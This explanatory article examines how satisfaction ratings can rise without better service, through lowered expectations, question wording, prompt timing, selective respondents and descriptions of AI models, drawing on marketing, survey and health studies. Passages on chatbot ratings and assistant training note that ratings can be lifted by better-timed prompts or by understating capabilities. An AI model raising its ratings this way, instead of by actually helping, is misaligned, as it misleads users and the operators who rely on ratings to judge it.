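# How satisfaction ratings can be raised through expectations, framing and rating prompts

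## What a satisfaction rating measures and what can change it

A satisfaction rating is a person's answer to the question of how satisfied they are with a service, a product or their life. Companies use ratings to compare products and staff, governments publish them as measures of well-being, and AI developers collect them to judge an assistant and sometimes to train it. Ratings are cheap to collect and come from the people whose satisfaction is being measured. They also change for reasons that have little to do with how well those people were served.

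Suppose a shop's support chatbot handles 10,000 conversations in March, solves the customer's problem in 6,200 of them and earns an average rating of 3.8 out of 5. In April it again solves 6,200 out of 10,000, but the average rises to 4.1. Perhaps the shop added a line to the greeting warning that the chatbot can't handle every request, and customers who expected it to fail were pleased with the result. The shop may instead have changed the question from "How satisfied are you with the outcome?" to "How satisfied are you with our assistant?", moved the rating prompt to just after a friendly goodbye, or stopped showing the prompt to customers who had asked for a human. The chatbot may also have been quicker and more polite, in which case customers did get better service. We can't tell from the average alone which explanation is right.

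Commercial dashboards produce such figures. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, part of the documentation for its chatbot-building tool Copilot Studio, defines the satisfaction score as an average over the sessions whose users responded to an end-of-session survey. The tool counts solved problems separately, but that count is not a reliable check on the score. It includes sessions marked "resolved confirmed", when the user says that the interaction succeeded, and "resolved implied", when the session times out and the assistant has no unfinished plan waiting for the user's input. A session could therefore count as "resolved implied" even if the customer read a wrong answer and left without responding.

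### From the event to the published average

Several steps separate the service a customer receives from the rating they give. One is perceived performance (*P*), the customer's view of how good the service was, which can differ a good deal from its actual quality. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, compared customers' ratings of a consumer-goods firm's support with estimates that the language model GPT-4.1 made from the transcripts, and then read all 83 conversations in which the two were at least two points apart. In 29 of them, the problem stayed unsolved in the chat but the customer still gave a rating near the top. For example, one customer wrote that a large bag was missing from an order. The assistant could not fix this but took down the details, and the customer gave it a 5 where the model had predicted a 2. In another 23, customers gave low ratings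 to conversations the model had scored well, in which the assistant was fluent and courteous but left the task partly undone.

The customer also had an expectation (*E*), either a prediction of what would happen or a view of what ought to happen. The difference between *P* and *E* is the disconfirmation, *D* = *P* − *E*. Two customers who each wait ten minutes can judge the wait differently if one expected two minutes and the other expected thirty. This comparison with expectations is the core of the expectancy-disconfirmation model, the standard account of satisfaction in marketing research. The comparison produces felt satisfaction (*S*), the person's own judgement of the experience.

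The person then has to turn felt satisfaction into an answer (*R*), and can express the same experience in quite different ways. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) describes a customer of an online fundraising platform who wrote civil messages about a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent, and then rated the exchange 1 out of 5, calling it "too convoluted".

Finally the firm averages the answers it has. Write *a* = 1 for a customer whom the firm asked and *b* = 1 for a customer who would answer if asked, with 0 otherwise. The published figure is then

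published average = Σ *a·b·R* / Σ *a·b* = mean(*R* | asked, answered),

where the sums run over all customers. What most readers of a dashboard want to know is closer to the mean of *S* over everyone who used the service. The two figures move together only if people keep translating *S* into *R* in the same way, and if those who answer keep standing in the same relation to those who do not.

Each way of raising a rating affects some part of this formula. Expectations affect *S* through *E*, and they can also affect *P*, since people who expect a good product may perceive it as better. Wording affects how *S* translates into *R*. Timing changes what people remember and feel when asked, and who is still there to answer. Selection affects *a* and *b*. The firm controls *a* completely and has considerable influence over *b*, because it decides how visible the prompt is and how much effort an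 answer takes.

Who answers deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because often only a small share of customers do. Of the 8,880 conversations that Hong and Potteiger examined, 537 carried a rating, about 6%. The model's estimate of satisfaction averaged 3.62 for those conversations and 2.91 for the rest. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the estimates correlated with customers' own ratings at only about 0.65 and nobody could check them on conversations without a rating. Both researchers also work at Dimension Labs, whose platform produces such estimates. On the fundraising platform that Potteiger studied, 3,911 of 70,450 conversations carried a rating, or 5.55%. Of those ratings, 2,755 were 5s and 355 were 3 or lower, but we don't know whether the other 94% of conversations would have been rated in the same proportions.

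### How a person arrives at an answer

Survey researchers have found that people work out an answer in stages rather than reading it directly from their experience. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes four steps: people interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, form a judgement from them, and select a response. The paper is about attitude surveys but also draws on studies of happiness and life satisfaction, and the same steps apply to a rating pop-up at the end of a chat.

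Interpretation means deciding what the question is about. In one experiment, Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people whether they favoured the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. 12.5% said they did after neutral questions, compared with 27.5% after questions on inflation, apparently because people then took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. In a replication with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the wording made the issue clear. "How did we do today?" is similarly vague. Customers could take it to be about the assistant, the refund policy or the shop as a whole, and what they see on the screen beforehand can influence which they choose.

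When people recall a conversation, they retrieve only a sample of it. That sample over-represents whatever comes to mind most easily, which may not be what mattered most. Memories are easier to retrieve when they are recent or prominent in the situation.

In the judging step, the person gives each retrieved item a value, weights the items and combines them, perhaps by averaging. Tourangeau and Rasinski took this description from the psychologist Norman Anderson. Changing the weights can turn a negative judgement into a positive one. In an invented example, a customer remembers a polite assistant, valued at +2, and a refused refund, valued at −3. With equal weights, the judgement is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5, or mildly dissatisfied. If the question draws attention to the assistant, so that politeness gets a weight of 0.8, the judgement becomes 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = +1.0. The values depend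 on the standard of comparison, which can be an expectation or another reference point. A refusal valued at −3 by someone who was sure of a refund might be valued at −1 by someone who had read the terms beforehand.

People fit their judgement to the available options, and often edit their answer after considering what they said earlier and how it will look. A customer who has just thanked the agent warmly may feel awkward about pressing 2.

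As a result, an answer can change while the underlying attitude does not. Tourangeau and Rasinski expected this problem to be worst when people have little interest and little time, because they then retrieve less from memory and rely more on cues in the situation. A rating prompt that someone wants to dismiss seems to fit that description at least as well as a survey interview does.

There are limits to how much answers can be changed. Tourangeau and Rasinski reported that many effects of earlier questions failed to replicate or appeared in the opposite direction. They also found that people with mixed views were the most susceptible, which suggests that a prompt will change a lukewarm customer's rating more than a furious one's. In a later review, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged that the model still produced useful research but neglected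 motivation and the social side of answering. Some people put less effort into every step, or skip steps and give any answer that seems acceptable.

### The common instruments

People usually use thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to rate a single response from an assistant, and stars to rate a product or a whole transaction. A customer satisfaction score (CSAT) normally comes from one question on a scale of 1 to 5. Copilot Studio reports the average and groups the answers into dissatisfied (1 and 2), neutral (3) and satisfied (4 and 5). ACSI's *The Science of Customer Satisfaction* describes the American Customer Satisfaction Index as a weighted average of three survey questions, within a statistical model in which expectations, perceived quality and perceived value drive satisfaction, which in turn drives complaints and loyalty. That model measures expectations (*E*) directly, but most dashboards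 don't, so their readers can't see when *E* changes.

Another common survey question is how likely the customer is to recommend the company to a friend or colleague, from 0 to 10. *Measuring Your Net Promoter Score*, by Bain, the consultancy behind the method, defines the score as the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. A changed answer therefore affects the score only if it moves the customer into a different group. If ten customers out of a hundred move from 6 to 7, the score rises by ten points. If they move from 7 to 8, the score stays the same, although the average answer rises by 0.1 in both cases. A company that wants a higher score has most to gain from customers just below a threshold, at 6 or 8.

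The best-known rating of life as a whole is the Cantril ladder, the single question on which the World Happiness Report bases its country ranking. It asks people to imagine steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and to say where they stand. It never mentions happiness or satisfaction. A similar question asks "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0, not at all, to 10, completely. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compared the two questions across three large international surveys and found that they produced different distributions of answers and different rankings of countries. Partly because of findings like this, the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a set of guidelines for national statistics offices, tells survey designers to change neither the phrasing nor the response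 scale. Even when both stay the same, ratings can still change with what people expected and who replies.

### Circumstances, wants, standards and answers

Suppose a customer of the shop is unhappy about waiting for a refund. The assistant can change the customer's circumstances by getting the refund paid. It can change what the customer wants by talking them into preferring store credit. It can change the standard they judge by, for instance by mentioning that refunds usually take three weeks, so that ten days feels quick. Or it can change only the answer, by using a rating prompt that leads the customer to give a 4 rather than a 3 for the same feeling.

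Health researchers have the longest experience of separating such changes, because patients with life-threatening illnesses sometimes report a stable or even improving quality of life. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define a "response shift" as an effect that occurs when a questionnaire's scores change in a way not fully explained by change in what it is meant to measure. They trace the idea to a 1976 typology of organisational change and describe three ways it can happen. In recalibration, a person's internal standard changes. Someone who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after renal colic has changed their idea of the worst pain imaginable. In reprioritization, the relative importance of different parts of life changes, as when relationships come to matter more than physical ability after a disabling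 car crash. In reconceptualization, the person's understanding of what the question covers changes. After a depression, for example, someone may count exhaustion as part of mental health.

Reprioritization is close to a change in wants. Recalibration, a shift in standards, can have two different effects. A patient who now compares herself with sicker people may feel better about her condition, in which case *S* has risen. Or she may feel the same as before but use the numbers differently, in which case only *R* has risen. Her score alone does not show which has happened. *Response shifting*, a 2026 synthesis of 14 qualitative health studies, found evidence of recalibration in patients' comparisons with their own earlier health and with people in poorer health, and in their prior expectations.

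Shifting standards can also make a provider look worse. Vanier and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which Howard and others evaluated a programme meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard's explanation was that they had learned to recognise dogmatism and now judged themselves more strictly.

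Changing the standard by which customers judge a service can be honest. If a shop tells customers the true waiting time for a refund and they are then less annoyed by the wait, they seem to have little to complain about. Understating what the service can do, so that ordinary performance looks impressive, also works by changing what customers compare the service with, but it should be judged differently because it misleads them. Influencing what people want raises separate questions about autonomy and manipulation. Influencing *reported* satisfaction is a narrower matter, which involves the standards people apply, the answers they give and the choice of who answers.

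When a team's bonus or an assistant's training depends on average reported satisfaction, a rise of 0.3 is rewarded equally whether it comes from more solved problems or from a better-timed prompt, and changing the prompt usually takes less work. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, make this argument about governments that adopt a national happiness index as their goal. Such a government can improve people's conditions, but it can also raise the index by influencing their perceptions through the media, rearranging the survey questions, leaving out prisoners and including tourists, or following up only with non-respondents who are likely to be happy. Citizens can distort the index too, since opponents of the government can register disapproval by claiming to be less happy than they are. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, raises the same two problems.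 Frey and Gallus reason from incentives and cite governments that hid public debt or dropped the long-term unemployed from the count, but they give no example of a manipulated happiness index. The same incentives can affect a team that doesn't intend to mislead anyone. If it tries many small changes and keeps those that raise the average, it will accumulate prompts that produce higher ratings along with improvements in service.

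## How expectations set beforehand change satisfaction

Managers often hear that they should promise little and deliver more. Disney parks, for example, decided to overstate the waiting times posted at their attractions so that visitors would never wait longer than they expected, as Caruelle, Lervik-Olsen and Gustafsson (2023) recount in *The clock is ticking*. The shop in the earlier example follows the same advice when it warns customers that its chatbot can't handle every request. Such a warning can raise ratings without any improvement in the service, because lower expectations are easier to beat, but it can also lead people to see the same service as worse. Studies suggest that, on average, this harm roughly cancels or outweighs the gain, although waiting times are a notable exception.

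### The expectancy-disconfirmation model

The marketing researcher Richard Oliver set out the model in two papers, from 1977 and 1980. Besides the comparison between performance and expectation, Oliver gave expectations an influence of their own. He tested the model in 1980 by surveying people before and after a flu vaccination programme. With the additions that later researchers made, it has these paths:

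- *E* → *D* is negative. For the same perceived performance, a customer who expected more experiences a smaller pleasant surprise or a larger disappointment.
- *P* → *D* is positive, since better performance is more likely to exceed any given expectation.
- *D* → *S* is positive. People like outcomes that beat their expectations and dislike outcomes that fall short.
- *E* → *S* is positive. The expectation serves as a starting point, and the final judgement stays somewhat close to it.
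- *P* → *S* is positive. A good meal is enjoyable even for a diner who knew it would be good.

Raising expectations therefore has two effects on satisfaction that work against each other. For a given level of perceived performance, the net effect is

(*E* → *D*) × (*D* → *S*) + (*E* → *S*).

The product is negative and the last term is positive. Promising little raises satisfaction only if the product is the larger of the two.

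Higher expectations can also raise perceived performance, as when a diner who has read a glowing review notices the sauce and overlooks the slow waiter. This *E* → *P* path adds another positive term, because higher perceived performance raises satisfaction both directly and through disconfirmation. Lowering expectations removes this benefit too.

### Contrast and assimilation

An expectation can pull a rating towards it, which psychologists call assimilation, or push the rating away, which they call contrast. For example, a customer with no prior view might give a shop's refund process 6 out of 10. If an advertisement had led her to expect a 9, contrast would leave her disappointed and lower her rating to perhaps 5, while assimilation would raise it to 7. If a warning had led her to expect a 3, contrast would raise her rating to 7 and assimilation would lower it to 5. The advice to promise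 little relies on contrast.

The usual explanation for contrast is adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge things by how they differ from what they are used to. Lukewarm water, for example, feels cold after a hot bath. Researchers have used cognitive dissonance to explain assimilation. Finding out that one was wrong is uncomfortable, and a person can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the product was much as expected. A simpler possibility is that expectations are useful information when quality is hard to judge, so it is sensible to give them some weight.

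These theories make opposite predictions, and researchers have often used both without saying when each applies. Schiebler (2019) argued in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* that this inconsistency limits what one can conclude from the literature. He also criticised the habit of asking people afterwards whether something was better than expected, because their answers mix what they expected beforehand with what they now remember expecting.

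One proposed way to reconcile the two forces is that the outcome depends on the size of the gap between expectation and experience. People overlook or smooth over a small difference, which produces assimilation, but they notice and exaggerate a large one. In the classic demonstration, a 1973 experiment, Rolph Anderson gave people increasingly flattering descriptions of the same ballpoint pen. Their opinion of the pen improved with the descriptions, until the most exaggerated one produced a lower opinion than a slightly more modest one.

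If this account is right, promising slightly less than one can deliver would lower satisfaction, because judgements follow the expectation when the gap is small. Only a large understatement would produce contrast and raise satisfaction, but it might also send many customers elsewhere. The account is also hard to test unless researchers say in advance where the threshold between small and large gaps lies. Otherwise, they can explain almost any result by placing the gap on one side of it or the other.

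Caruelle and colleagues estimated a threshold for waiting in a study with 15 different wait times. Satisfaction declined only mildly when people waited somewhat longer than expected, but fell at an accelerating rate once the wait was more than 238% longer than expected. For someone who expected to wait four minutes, the threshold is about 13.5 minutes. The percentage is unlikely to be the same for a refund or a hotel room.

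### What happens when the effects are added up

In 2022, Zhang, Chen and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the model for public services, using 163 correlations from 17 studies. They estimated *E* → *D* at −0.248, *D* → *S* at 0.397 and the direct path *E* → *S* at +0.157. The net effect of expectations on satisfaction is then

−0.248 × 0.397 + 0.157 = −0.098 + 0.157 ≈ +0.06.

These figures are standardised, so if a public agency promised less and lowered expectations by one standard deviation, which is a large change, satisfaction would fall by only about 0.06 standard deviations. On a five-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 1, the average might move from 4.00 to 3.94.

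The sum is only illustrative, because the paths come from different sets of studies. The calculation therefore multiplies a link found among some groups of citizens by one found partly among others. Results also varied widely between studies, so low expectations may raise satisfaction with some services and lower it with others, even if the average effect is near zero.

Some researchers measure disconfirmation by subtracting each person's rating of expectations (*E*) from their rating of performance (*P*), instead of asking whether things went better than expected. This builds in a negative link between expectations and disconfirmation, because *E* is subtracted to calculate disconfirmation. If *E* and *P* have the same spread and correlate at *r*, the correlation between *E* and *P* − *E* is −√((1 − *r*)/2). At *r* = 0.3 it is −0.59, even if nobody in the study ever compared the service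 with their expectations. Someone who rates their expectations too high by mistake will also look disappointed. Subtraction therefore tends to make contrast look stronger than it is.

*Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction* (Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck, 2025) is a larger meta-analysis, covering consumer products and services. It combines 168 independent studies, with 184 samples, and estimates all the paths jointly on data from 61,008 people. The table compares the estimates from its web appendix, *Quantification and Moderator Analysis of Different Types of Disconfirmation Scales*, with the figures for public services.

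| Path | Zhang and colleagues | Schiebler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *E* → *D* | −0.248 | −0.015 |
| *D* → *S* | 0.397 | 0.368 |
| *E* → *S*, through *D* | −0.098 | −0.005 |
| *E* → *S*, directly | +0.157 | +0.111 |
| Net effect of *E* on *S* | +0.06 | +0.11 |

In the consumer data, people who expected more were no more likely to feel let down (the confidence interval for *E* → *D* runs from −0.12 to +0.09), and they were slightly more satisfied (the interval for the direct path runs from +0.04 to +0.18). The data therefore show almost none of the benefit that low promises should bring by preventing disappointment.

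The net effect of +0.11 is correct only if expectations don't change perceived performance. In the same data, the two correlated at 0.296. If expectations caused all of that correlation, raising them would also add 0.296 × (0.349 + 0.553 × 0.368) ≈ 0.16, for a total of about +0.27. Here 0.349 is the direct path from performance to satisfaction, and 0.553 is the path from performance to disconfirmation. The true total is probably lower, since people often expect good service from a company because it has served them well before. But any such increase weakens the case for making low promises.

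The consumer estimates also have problems. Most of the studies were surveys, and many asked about expectations, performance and satisfaction at the same time. A pleased customer may give high ratings throughout, and may recall having expected good things. In a 2013 survey of 1,450 people by Forrest Morgeson, those who reported higher expectations were *more* likely to say that the service had exceeded them, with a correlation of 0.54. This makes little sense if people were comparing the service with an earlier prediction, but is easy to understand if they reconstructed their expectations afterwards.

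Asking people whether something was better or worse than they expected may also be too similar to asking whether they were satisfied. Answers to the two questions correlated at around 0.6, and a trend line fitted across the studies rises from 0.48 in 1980 to 0.69 in 2020. Schiebler concluded in his dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the meta-analysis, that the data do not show disconfirmation and satisfaction to be distinct. If they are partly the same judgement, the path from disconfirmation to satisfaction (*D* → *S*) overstates how much a pleasant surprise adds.

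Results also vary widely between studies. The spread reported in the appendix by Schiebler and colleagues implies that the true correlation between expectations and satisfaction could be anywhere from about −0.14 to +0.68, depending on the product, the people and the method. A shop can't assume that the average applies to its own refund process.

Faulty memory is less of a problem in experiments, and their results are mostly similar. The appendix lists correlations between expectations and satisfaction for 26 experimental samples, of which 21 are positive, though often tiny, and five are negative. The clearest exceptions are two product experiments by Ross and Kraft from 1983, with 160 people each, where the correlations were −0.16 and −0.22. In Schiebler's own experiment, expectations had no effect on satisfaction, and only the product's performance mattered.

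Performance affects satisfaction much more than expectations do throughout. In the joint model, a one-standard-deviation improvement in perceived performance is associated with a rise of about 0.55 in satisfaction, roughly five times the net effect of expectations. The direction of the performance effect is also more consistent.

### The street-cleanliness experiments

Public administration researchers became interested in the model because people judge governments, too, against what they expected. Van Ryzin noted in *Citizen expectations and government performance* that several studies had already applied it to public services. But the evidence had come mainly from surveys, which can't show whether expectations affect satisfaction. *Revisiting the expectancy disconfirmation model*, a conference paper, described Van Ryzin's 2013 experiment as the only one to have tested the full model by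 then.

In a two-by-two online experiment, Van Ryzin gave people a statement that led them to expect either clean or dirty streets, then showed them photographs of streets that were fairly clean or fairly dirty. The statements were assigned at random, so the two groups did not differ systematically beforehand. Van Ryzin could therefore measure the effect of expectations by comparing the groups' responses to the same photographs, and the effect of performance by comparing responses to the clean and dirty photographs. The results supported the model's main links.

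FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one mixed and one successful replication of Van Ryzin's *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy-Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction*. Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu ran the mixed one in 2017. Two of their three studies reproduced Van Ryzin's findings. In the other, people used the statement about expectations to reinterpret what they had already experienced, so a hint that the service was good made them remember it as better. This is assimilation of a past experience to a later expectation, and it could affect ratings for any shop that describes its own service in its rating requests.

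Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *A replication of "an experimental test..."*, repeated Van Ryzin's experiment outside Western countries, in Hong Kong in 2017 and Shenzhen in 2021, and found support for the original results in both cities. An outline of the Hong Kong project, *Citizen Expectancy-Disconfirmation Theory*, describes a sample of 1,000 citizens and four two-by-two experiments on services including street cleanliness and air quality.

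An experiment can confirm every link in the model, including the negative effect of expectations on disconfirmation, and still find that people who expected more end up more satisfied. These successes therefore don't by themselves support promising less. The two studies in which Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu reproduced the original pattern seem to be examples. The appendix by Schiebler and colleagues records a correlation between expectations and satisfaction of +0.12 in one, with 309 people, and +0.22 in the other, with 173. In the third study, with 165 people, it was +0.39. Satisfaction was more strongly correlated with perceived performance, meaning what people thought of the streets, in all three studies (0.34, 0.83 and 0.41 respectively).

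### When lower expectations can help

The results conflict partly because some studies ask about predictive expectations (what will happen) and others about normative ones (what ought to happen). Someone may predict that a refund will take three weeks while believing it ought to take three days.

Boulding, Kalra and colleagues found in 1993 that raising what people thought a company *would* do improved their later opinion of its service, while raising what they thought it *should* do worsened that opinion. A company that follows the usual advice to lower expectations may therefore lower the wrong one. Telling customers "Our refunds are slow" lowers their prediction but not their sense of what they are owed, so it can pull their opinion down toward the prediction (assimilation) without removing the grounds for complaint. Telling them how long refunds take across the industry is more likely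 to work, because it might change what they consider reasonable.

Simple correlations don't show this pattern. In the four samples where the appendix lists normative expectations alone, those expectations correlate positively with satisfaction, from 0.14 to 0.47. People who think a service ought to be good usually also predict that it will be, so a simple correlation mixes the two influences, which Boulding's team separated.

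How closely people examine the experience may matter too. In 1999, Geers and Lassiter asked people to watch a film and mark where one meaningful unit ended and the next began. Viewers who divided it into large units enjoyed it more if they had expected to, which is assimilation. Those who divided it into small units took in more detail, and their enjoyment moved away from the expectation. On this view, customers who examine a product carefully notice how it differs from its description, while hurried customers rely on the description to judge it.

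That fits Tourangeau and Rasinski's point that people with little time or interest rely on whatever cues are at hand. It also suggests that low promises work poorly with quick rating pop-ups, where a customer who remembers "this assistant often makes mistakes" may base the answer on that. But the evidence for the difference is thin, and closer attention may not produce contrast. In 1997, Shaffer and Sherrell compared services that mattered more and less to customers. Expectations correlated with satisfaction at 0.62 in the high-involvement group and 0.41 in the low-involvement group, with only about 60 people in each. If anything, satisfaction tracked expectations more closely among customers who cared more.

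The advice is most likely to work for attributes that customers can easily measure. A customer who expected to wait twenty minutes and waited ten can check the time, and is unlikely to remember the wait as twenty. Perceived performance then stays close to the facts, and the comparison with the expectation has more influence. The quality of legal advice is harder to judge, so an expectation can more easily change the customer's opinion of it. An AI system's answers probably fall somewhere in between, since users can check some and not others.

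### Announced waiting times

*Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments* (Ansari, Debo and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of deliberately overstating waits. The researchers built a machine-learning tool that predicted each patient's wait and ran it within an urban emergency department's records system. Some patients were told the median prediction, which about half of similar patients would exceed. Others were told the 70th percentile, which about three in ten would exceed, or the 90th, which one in ten would.

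Emergency department patients who heard the 70th percentile estimate of their wait time were the most satisfied. Hearing the 90th percentile raised satisfaction less, and hearing the median had no effect. Tuck School of Business' *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments* reports an average gain of 21% from hearing a wait time, while an earlier account of the research, DePaul University's *Emergency Room Patients' Satisfaction Grows When They Are Given Wait Times* (2021), reports 18%.

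DePaul University presents this partly as a benefit of transparency, and Ansari recalled patients who disliked waiting four hours but were glad someone had told them. The null result for the median suggests that information alone was not enough. Most of the gain seems to have come from overstating the wait. According to the same account, patients who waited longer than announced were less satisfied than patients who waited equally long after an overestimate. This comparison is close to ideal because only the announced wait differed.

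Ansari and colleagues explained the pattern with two effects. The initial effect is that being told to expect a long wait is unpleasant and makes the wait itself more unpleasant. The end effect occurs later, when the patient compares the actual wait with the announced one. Following prospect theory, they assumed that patients are more displeased by waiting a minute longer than announced than they are pleased by waiting a minute less.

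A small calculation shows why the best announcement can lie between an honest guess and a gross exaggeration. Suppose that each announced minute costs *c* points of satisfaction, each minute below the announcement earns *g*, and each minute above it costs *λg*, with *λ* greater than 1. If the hospital adds a minute to the announcement, a patient who ends up waiting less than announced gains *g*. One who waits longer is spared a loss of *λg*. When a share *F* of patients wait less than announced, the extra minute changes average satisfaction by

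*gF* + *λg*(1 − *F*) − *c*.

The net benefit of announcing an extra minute falls as *F* rises, because the extra minute can save fewer patients from disappointment. It reaches zero at *F* = (*λg* − *c*) / (*g*(*λ* − 1)). With invented values of *g* = 1, *λ* = 2 and *c* = 1.3, the best choice is *F* = 0.7, the 70th percentile. If long announcements bothered patients less, with *c* = 1.1, the best choice would be the 90th percentile.

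Caruelle and colleagues found results that at first seem to contradict this. In one experiment, 191 people contacted what they thought was a restaurant chain's customer service and waited 92, 237 or 382 seconds for an agent. The middle wait was the average that people in a pretest had expected. Compared with that wait, the short one raised satisfaction with the waiting time by 23.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while the long one lowered it by only 10. The researchers suggest that people play down lost time by telling themselves they couldn't have done much with those few minutes anyway.

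In that experiment, though, the waits also differed. People who waited 92 seconds got faster service as well as a pleasant surprise, and the design can't separate the effects of the two. It therefore provides little evidence of what a company would gain by changing only the expectation.

Their next study is more useful here because it compared customers' own expectations with an estimate from the retailer. The researchers asked 301 people to imagine queuing in a grocery store and waiting exactly as long as expected, five minutes less, or five minutes more. Half the scenarios included a sign with an estimated waiting time. The averages below show satisfaction with the wait.

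| | Customer's own expectation | Store's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes shorter | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| As expected | 57.0 | 70.7 |
| Five minutes longer | 44.9 | 42.4 |

Without a sign, a wait that was shorter than expected raised satisfaction more than a longer one lowered it. With a sign, the pattern reversed, and a shorter wait added 12 points while a longer one took away 28. Caruelle and colleagues had predicted that customers would treat a store's estimate as a promise and late service as breaking it. But the sign made the largest difference among customers whose wait matched the estimate, who were almost 14 points happier than those who had relied on their own guess. The reversal was clear for satisfaction with the wait, but weaker and not statistically significant for satisfaction with the whole visit.

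These numbers help explain the hospital's null result. Suppose a store's estimate is right on average, but customers are equally likely to wait five minutes less or more than estimated. Average satisfaction is then (82.5 + 42.4) / 2, or about 62. Without an estimate, and with the same errors, it would be (80.4 + 44.9) / 2, or about 63. An unbiased but imprecise estimate therefore doesn't raise average satisfaction, because lower ratings from customers who feel misled offset higher ratings from those who are pleasantly surprised.

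If the store instead adds five minutes to the estimate, half of its customers wait the estimated time and half wait ten minutes less. Assuming ten minutes early is at least as good as five, the average rises to about 77. This calculation leaves out the initial effect, because people who only imagine a queue don't have to stand in it after reading a discouraging sign. *Dual Perspectives of Customer Wait Time Perception* (2026), a meta-analysis, attributes conflicting explanations in this field to researchers' use of two models, expectancy-disconfirmation and one that treats waiting as a psychological cost. The hospital experiment suggests that both matter, at different times during the wait.

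A hospital can quote a longer wait than it expects without saying anything false. It could tell a patient that seven in ten similar patients see a doctor within 50 minutes, which would be true and more informative than a single number. Presenting 50 minutes as the best estimate of the wait would be misleading. The honest wording might not raise satisfaction as much, because patients might pay less attention to a figure given with a probability.

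Hospitals have a financial reason to raise patients' ratings, because Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, ties part of its payments to them. Ansari and colleagues recommend moderately overestimating waits as a cheap way to improve both satisfaction and hospital finances. Patients would wait as long as before. They may well feel better, in which case *S* has risen along with *R*, but a payment meant to reward better care would go to a hospital that had only changed its announcements. Laurens Debo, one of the researchers, expects patients to eventually work out the padding and subtract it, which is one of several reasons gains from lowered expectations may not last.

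### People who lower their own expectations, and people who leave

In 2001, Kopalle and Lehmann examined whether customers lower their own expectations in order to be more satisfied later. People who react strongly to outcomes that are better or worse than expected, a trait the researchers called disconfirmation sensitivity, tended to have lower expectations, while perfectionists had higher ones.

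Customers who expect little may be the ones who most enjoy a pleasant surprise, so if surveys find them satisfied, it does not follow that a company could satisfy others by lowering their expectations. A warning may also do little for people who have already prepared for the worst, even though the theory suggests that they have the most to gain from it. Bracing for a bad outcome is unpleasant too, and a rating given afterwards won't reflect that. Someone who spends a fortnight convinced that a refund will never arrive, for example, may be delighted when it does and rate the company on that feeling.

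Low promises also deter buyers. Kopalle and Lehmann modelled this trade-off in 2006 for a firm entering a new market. A company that claims higher quality attracts more first-time buyers, but some are disappointed and don't return. Claiming less attracts fewer buyers but satisfies a larger share of them. The best claim depends on how much people rely on advertising to form their expectations and how much disappointment affects later sales, so understatement is not always best.

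The same trade-off can be more serious in a hospital. Ansari told DePaul University that excessive waits are the main reason patients become dissatisfied or leave the emergency department. A patient who needs to see a doctor might go home after hearing the 90th-percentile estimate, even though the actual wait would probably have been much shorter.

The shop's warning could do similar damage. Suppose the shop tells 10,000 visitors that its chatbot often fails, and 1,500 of them give up before typing anything. If the chatbot still solves 62% of the problems it receives, it solves 5,270 rather than 6,200. The average rating can rise anyway, because the customers who stayed may be pleasantly surprised and those who left never see the rating prompt.

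## How descriptions of an AI system change the ratings users give it

Most people learn something about an AI system before they use it, such as its model name, its place on a leaderboard or a notice that it can make mistakes. Companies can change these descriptions without changing the system, and experiments have found that doing so changes users' ratings. A flattering description seems to raise ratings slightly, but a modest one may work better if the company asks users whether the system exceeded their expectations.

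### One model, three descriptions

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six language models to work with, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. They used public benchmark rankings to sort each family into a bottom, middle and top tier, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at the top.

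Before starting, participants saw a page with a model's name, its release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to those of other models in the family. A third of them read an accurate description of the model they were about to use, a third read about a stronger model, and a third read about a weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5 might have believed it was GPT-5. They then used the chatbot to recreate a target image, write a message applying for a sales job, and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms. The best entry in each task won $10.

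Participants rated the chatbot's usefulness and intelligence before the first task and after the last. These are the averages before use. The usefulness scale also covers ease of use.

| | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

Most of the gap in intelligence ratings came from the modest description, which lowered the rating by 0.54 points compared with an accurate one. The flattering description raised it by only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance.

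After the tasks, people in the oversold group lowered their ratings and people in the undersold group raised theirs. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close, so the flattering description still had some effect after three tasks with the actual model. The size of that effect is unclear because the paper shows how far each group's ratings moved but does not give the averages after use. It also reports no test of whether the remaining gap could be due to chance.

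The design may even have put the oversold group at a disadvantage. A top-tier model can't be described as better than it is, so nobody in that group used one, and two-thirds used a bottom-tier model. In the undersold group, two-thirds used a top-tier model. If people notice quality at all, this difference should have lowered the oversold group's ratings relative to the undersold group's.

### Higher ratings and pleasant surprises

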